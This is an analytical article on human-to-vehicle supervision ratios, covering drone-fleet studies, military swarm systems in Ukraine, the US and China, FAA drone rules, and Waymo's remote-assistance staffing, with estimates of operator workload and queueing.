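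### Fifteen drones without group orders

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) did compare different fleet sizes, though with much smaller fleets. Its interface also uses a headset and a miniature model of the site. Six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, inspected the outside of five simulated buildings with 5, 10 and 15 drones. Each mission lasted seven minutes, and the order of the fleet sizes varied between pilots.

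The drones chose which wall to inspect, planned their paths and returned when their batteries ran low. The pilots had to relaunch them after charging, take over when a drone lost its GPS signal, and reroute drones to spread them more evenly, all one drone at a time. Xu and colleagues paused each mission three times, hid the display and asked the pilots about the progress of the inspection and the state of the drones.

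| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

Xu and colleagues put the limit at around ten drones, but the pilots' awareness of the drones' status had already fallen sharply by ten and barely changed between ten and fifteen. Five looks better supported for missions where safety depends on noticing a drone in trouble. Most of the professional pilots also thought five was realistic for actual flights.

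The fall in output per drone with 15 drones is harder to interpret. Multiplying the average output per drone by the number of drones gives totals of about 198, 382 and 482 inspection points, so the larger fleets still covered more. But the site had only 532 points. The 15-drone fleet covered about nine-tenths of them, and some drones may have run short of useful work near the end. A test at a larger site would show how much of the fall came from the pilots.

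One part of the awareness score, which measured how well pilots could identify the buildings where drones were working, rose from 0.65 with five drones to 0.80 with fifteen. Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to the display, which showed each building's scan as it grew. The question may also be easier with fifteen drones, because it is more likely that every building has a drone working on it.

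Xu and colleagues estimated fan-out before the main test, using times from three trial pilots and the expected number of problems. A drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for about 25 seconds on average, which gives a fan-out of 10.6. The percentages here are calculated from their times and rates to show how much group orders might help.

| Task | Seconds each time | Share of the pilot's time per drone |
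|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | 51 | 4.9% |
| Recovery from GPS loss | 38 | 3.6% |
| Relaunching | 5 | 1.0% |
| Total | – | 9.4% |

If a pilot can be busy 70% of the time, she can supervise seven drones by these figures. Fifteen would take 141% of her time, so she would have to skip some tasks. The pilots mostly gave up rerouting. One said he could think about strategy with a small fleet, but with a large one he concentrated on keeping the drones safe.

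Two pilots suggested controlling the drones in groups, for instance one group per building. If group commands removed all the rerouting and relaunching work, only the GPS failures would remain, and the same calculation would give a limit of 19 drones. The real number would be lower because group commands also take time. Supervising many more than 19 would require drones that can recover from GPS loss by themselves, however good the group commands are. Xu and colleagues also warn that drones in a group can be in very different states, so a command that suits most of them may be wrong for one with a low battery.

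### When the group changes size

A swarm rarely keeps the same number of vehicles throughout a mission. On 16 November, the commander launched a large group within seconds, and the simulated enemies soon disabled much of it. Hunt and colleagues studied how such changes affect the person watching by showing people short clips of drones and asking them which colour had vanished.

Hunt and colleagues ran two studies. In the first, 16 people saw between 4 and 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people saw between 8 and 24 drones, with changes of up to 16. Workload lingered after a small decrease in the number of drones. After a small increase, people tended to report the same workload as people who had been at the new number all along, or less. Changes of four gave a similar but weaker pattern.

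Hunt and colleagues think that these differences faded after larger changes because a sudden jump makes people start afresh, and several participants described large jumps as surprising or stressful. But participants rated their surprise fairly low, at about 2.3 out of 5 for increases and 1.9 for decreases. The explanation remains a guess, because the differences in workload were modest to begin with and the experiment did not measure whether people had changed their approach.

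Hunt and colleagues suggest adding vehicles a few at a time and removing them in larger steps. Adding them gradually would be easy to try with a prepared plan, since a commander can already start the plan's parts separately. It might also reduce the blockages that form when many drones take off together, although the mission would take longer to start. Removing vehicles in larger steps is less practical, because they often leave a swarm when they fail.

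## What ratios have deployed systems reached?

In everyday use, military drones often need several people each. Even the smallest can need up to six people to control and maintain it unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (The Straits Times, 2026), which first appeared in The Economist.

Software that replaces pilots leaves most of a drone team in place. Suppose each drone needs a team of six, including one pilot. Three drones then need 18 people, or 16 if one pilot can direct all three. This triples the number of drones per pilot but raises the number per person by only an eighth.

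### Small swarms in Ukraine

In September 2025 the Ukrainian company Swarmer reportedly had its first success with one operator controlling three drones, a scout and two bombers. The operator finds a target with the scout, and the bombers attack it automatically. The operator therefore searches with only one camera, which is much easier than running three reconnaissance drones. Swarmer also claims to have tested swarms of up to 25 drones, but one person can't necessarily supervise that many.

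Another Ukrainian company, Sine Engineering, makes Pasika, a system whose attack drones fly themselves to a chosen area and circle there until the operator orders them to strike targets she has identified. The drones can wait for her attention only while their batteries last. An operator in Ukraine's National Guard told the newspaper that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that individual drones might have been too slow to stop. This is one user's opinion, and it includes no hit rate or number of drones per operator.

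Reports of much larger attacks don't show how many drones each operator supervised either. In March 2026, Russian military commentators described strikes by 300 to 400 Ukrainian drones along a narrow front. The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role, but each drone could also have had its own pilot.

Some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, largely because the radio networks that link the drones are hard to scale up. If the analysts are right, communications will limit the size of these swarms before the operator's attention does.

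### Three drones, ten drones and 96

In early 2026, the US Department of War released a video of a live-fire test from its Swarm Forge programme. One soldier supervised three small attack drones as they struck three separate targets, according to the Polish technology site CHIP. The soldier gave general orders instead of steering the drones, and Nemyx, software from the American company Auterion, coordinated the attack. If a drone loses contact with the operator, it continues its task, and the operator cannot stop it until the link returns, as with DARPA's CODE aircraft.

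The video shows that the arrangement can work, but it doesn't show how often. A useful test would also measure how many attacks failed and how well the operator could tell real targets from false ones.

Sweden showed a larger group in January 2025. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a video of ten quadcopters sending pictures to people on the ground. Saab, the Swedish defence company that helped develop the control software, said one operator could assign tasks to one or more swarms, for instance from a mobile phone. The drones are for surveillance, so the operator doesn't have to approve strikes, but someone still has to interpret the pictures. The Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics also claims to have demonstrated one operator controlling several drones, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*.

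The highest military figure here comes from China, where one command vehicle in a system called Atlas can reportedly manage up to 96 drones. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* describes state television footage of the system, broadcast in March 2026. The broadcaster compared managing that many drones to one person flying 100 kites on a single string. In the demonstration, software supposedly picked out a command vehicle from three similar-looking targets and sent drones to attack it.

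Nobody has independently verified these claims. Two launch vehicles carry 48 drones each, so 96 may be the number of drones the equipment can launch and connect. Atlas also has a command vehicle and a support vehicle, so it needs at least four crews. If each crew had two people, the system would have 12 drones per person, even if one person gave all the orders.

### The Pentagon's search for an orchestrator

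The American military is also looking for software that would let one operator direct a mixed fleet of air, ground and sea vehicles. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, launched a competition for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator with prizes of up to $100 million. The software is meant to turn a commander's spoken, written or touch-based orders into coordinated action (Jamison, 2026, *DIU, DAWG & Navy Launch $100M Prize Challenge for Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator*).

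Vendors compete in rounds of increasing difficulty, and those that don't complete a round drop out. The evaluators run live tests and consider whether the software reduces the operator's workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. These tests are a better basis for a ratio than a promotional video, provided the department publishes team sizes and failures as well as successes.

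The Pentagon held a competition for software that lets one operator command mixed drone fleets, and said it would publish the results when the competition ended. It had not done so by 19 November 2026, when it announced that the programme had advanced. The announcement, as relayed in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), does not give a number of vehicles per operator.

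Scout AI (2026), an American defence company, has demonstrated a similar product with one ground vehicle and several drones. Its software writes a plan and submits it to the commander for approval before acting. It then adjusts the plan during the mission, for example by redirecting other vehicles when a drone identifies the target. The effect on the commander's workload depends on whether she must also approve these changes.

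### Delivery drones

Civil operators do not have to identify targets, so higher ratios should be easier to reach. For small drones, the main obstacle in the United States has been legal. Part 107, the standard rules for these drones, bars one person from operating several at once, according to *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) by ASSURE, a research alliance that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds to inform its drone rules.

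Delivery companies can also obtain certificates under Part 135, the FAA's rules for small air carriers. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) reports seven certified drone operators. These operators are companies, so the figure doesn't measure how many drones each person supervises.

New rules, known as Part 108, are meant to make it routine to fly drones beyond the operator's sight. Under the proposed version, each company would appoint an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety, compliance and adequate staff training, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). A flight coordinator would have "tactical oversight" of the aircraft, a role that Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* compares to a pilot's. In *Part 108*, Woolpert, a consultancy that surveys land by air, expects operators to manage several drones through a simplified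 interface that needs little input.

The FAA sent the final Part 108 rule for White House review on 10 July 2026. Its contents were not yet public when Harrison (2026) reported this in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*. If a rule sets a maximum number of drones per person, that number is a legal limit and does not measure how many a person can supervise well.

### A hundred drones in a computer model

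The ASSURE study, which is sometimes relevant to claims about one person supervising a hundred delivery drones, used computer models instead of human supervisors. Julie Adams of the OFFSET team and her colleagues modeled one supervisor in charge of up to 100 identical drones. The drones flew themselves, and each trip lasted at most 20 minutes. The models covered only the flights to and from the customer, not take-off, delivery or landing.

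The researchers ran 8,875 simulations of normal work, varying the length of shifts, the number of drones and how fast they launched. The number of drones and the number launched together often had the largest effects on workload, but most effects were small or negligible.

That result partly reflects how the model calculates workload. The modelling software originally added the same amount of work for every extra drone. Adams and colleagues considered this unrealistic and found no suitable data on people supervising more than about 10 to 15 drones, so they chose a logarithmic function based on research into visual search. With this function, going from 10 drones to 100 adds only as much work as going from 1 to 10. This may describe scanning a map fairly well, but tests with real supervisors would have to confirm it.

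The number of drones launched can also exceed the number in the air at once. In one modeled case, 100 drones took off over 50 minutes, one every 30 seconds. Each trip lasted at most 20 minutes, so at most about 40 drones could be flying at the same time.

The researchers also modelled three emergencies: a lost control link, a mid-air collision and an emergency elsewhere in the airspace. In the best case, the supervisor handed the affected drones to a second supervisor who dealt only with unexpected events. In the worst case for the lost link and the collision, she handled the problem herself while still supervising the other drones, and her workload rose more than in the best case. An emergency elsewhere in the airspace eventually reduced her workload, because drones had to land, leaving fewer to watch.

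The project originally included tests with people, but the team dropped them in 2021 to do more modelling, partly because no suitable systems were available. The study is therefore useful for deciding what to test, such as who should take over a failed drone, but it doesn't show that one person can safely supervise 100 drones.

A NASA simulation tested people, but with much smaller fleets. In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Monk, Rorie and colleagues, military drone pilots supervised one, three and five large drones in busy civil airspace. Software warned them when another aircraft was getting too close. The pilots also had to send the drones to circle a series of places for a set time, and occasionally search for something with a camera.

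The pilots could still keep a safe distance from other traffic with five drones, but their efficiency on the missions fell drastically. They took about 12 seconds to respond to a warning with one drone and 15 seconds with either three or five. When two drones had conflicts at once, pilots took 30 seconds to respond for the drone they were not already looking at, twice as long as when only that drone had a conflict.

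### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis provide figures from much larger fleets in daily service. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the staff who help their vehicles remotely. Most of these staff do not drive the vehicles. When a vehicle encounters something confusing, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request for help, and a person suggests what to do. The vehicle's software then determines whether the suggestion is safe.

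Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, declined to give Senator Markey its operator-to-vehicle ratio, calling it confidential. But Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars in the fleet.

| What is counted | Cars per agent |
|---|---|
| All cars, and agents on duty | 43 |
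| Cars moving at an average moment, and agents on duty | 23 |
| All cars, and agents employed | 10 |

The second row is based on Waymo's figure of four million miles a week and an assumed average speed of 15 miles an hour for moving cars, which gives an average of about 1,600 cars moving at any moment. The third row is based on an assumed 40-hour week for each agent, so covering 70 positions around the clock takes about 294 people. Even the lowest figure leaves out mechanics, cleaners and depot staff.

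A Waymo agent answers one request, usually within seconds, and then returns to a shared pool. Agents do not monitor vehicles continuously, so none of these figures means that one agent watches 43 cars. Some of the 70 agents belong to a specialist team that deals with collisions, police and towing.

The ratio also doesn't measure how much help the cars need. Waymo's 400,000 trips a week are about 34 trips an hour for each agent on duty. If a request took 20 seconds and agents were busy 70% of the time, each could answer 126 requests an hour, or nearly four per trip. The same 70 agents would therefore be enough whether cars requested help that often or hardly ever.

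*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo did say that requests per mile had fallen and that its cars resolve most requests before an agent answers. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its requests in 2022 and that this share had since fallen to 6%. If all other requests had stayed equally frequent, total requests would have fallen by about 89%, but Motional gave no totals.

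As a last resort, Tesla's remote staff may also drive a stuck car themselves, at up to 10 miles an hour. While doing so, an operator controls only that car, whatever the size of the fleet.

### Why a robotaxi ratio doesn't transfer to combat

The table puts Waymo beside the military systems. Its ratio is calculated from the company's figures.

| System | Vehicles per operator | What the operator decides | Other staff | Who makes the claim | Performance data |
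|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted small drone, 2026 | One drone for up to six people | Flight path and targets | Included in the six | The Straits Times | None given |
| Swarmer, September 2025 | 3 | Target, using the scout | Not given | Press reports | One reported success |
| Pasika, 2026 | Not given | Targets and when to strike | Not given | Company and a user | None given |
| Swarm Forge, early 2026 | 3 | Targets and general orders | Not given | US Department of War | Video only |
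| Saab swarm, January 2025 | 10 drones shown | Tasks for each swarm | Not given | Company | Video only |
| Atlas, March 2026 | Up to 96 per command vehicle | Unclear | Launch and support crews | Chinese state television | No independent check |
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, 2026 | None published | Aims, limits and priorities | Not given | US Department of War | Results still to come |
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 43 per agent on duty | Advice when a car asks | Mechanics, depot staff and others | Company | Crash rates, but not how often agents help |

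A robotaxi can usually wait for an operator to answer. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that if nobody responded, a truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A small drone has less time to wait because it can typically fly for only about 30 minutes (Gosselin-Malo), and a moving target may disappear much sooner.

Pooling also makes the robotaxi ratio look better than it would for a lone operator. If 70 agents are busy 70% of the time, an average of 21 are free, so a car hardly ever waits, provided most agents can handle its request. If one operator were equally busy with her own group of vehicles, each 20-second request would wait an average of 23 seconds, by the queueing formula used earlier. A military unit could pool its operators too, but only if its radio links hold up and any operator may command any vehicle.

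An enemy can also make many vehicles need help at once. Suppose one operator supervises 43 vehicles and each needs 20 seconds of help once an hour. The requests take up 24% of the operator's time if they arrive at random. If jamming makes all 43 vehicles need help together, the last one waits 14 minutes, almost half of a small drone's flight.

Judging targets also takes time. If each of Atlas's 96 drones had a different target and one operator spent five minutes identifying each target, the job would take eight hours. The operator could finish faster only if many drones shared a target, software chose the targets, or she spent much less time checking.

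Mistakes also have different consequences for drones and cars. Nobody can undo a drone strike on the wrong target. A car can reject bad advice and stop, although this safeguard can fail. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information.

### Bad days

Civil companies can reduce demand when their staff are overloaded. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and can bring in more people, transfer requests to another centre or make fewer cars available. An army under attack may be unable to reduce demand, because it most needs its vehicles when it is busiest.

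A failure can also spread from one vehicle to others. Russia's V2U attack drones have wings of different colours so that each can recognise the one ahead and attack the next target in order of priority. If a drone loses sight of the one ahead, it may attack out of turn and cause the drones behind it to make mistakes too. An operator who had planned to handle one faulty drone might then have to handle several.

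Staffing for these moments can lower the ratio substantially. In the ASSURE arrangement, a separate supervisor handles emergencies. If ten ordinary supervisors each have 100 delivery drones, adding one emergency supervisor brings the average to 91 drones per person. If a storm then causes problems for 50 drones at once and each takes two minutes to deal with, the last one waits 98 minutes, far longer than its flight. Dealing with all 50 within ten minutes would take ten emergency supervisors, which would reduce the ratio to 50 drones per person.
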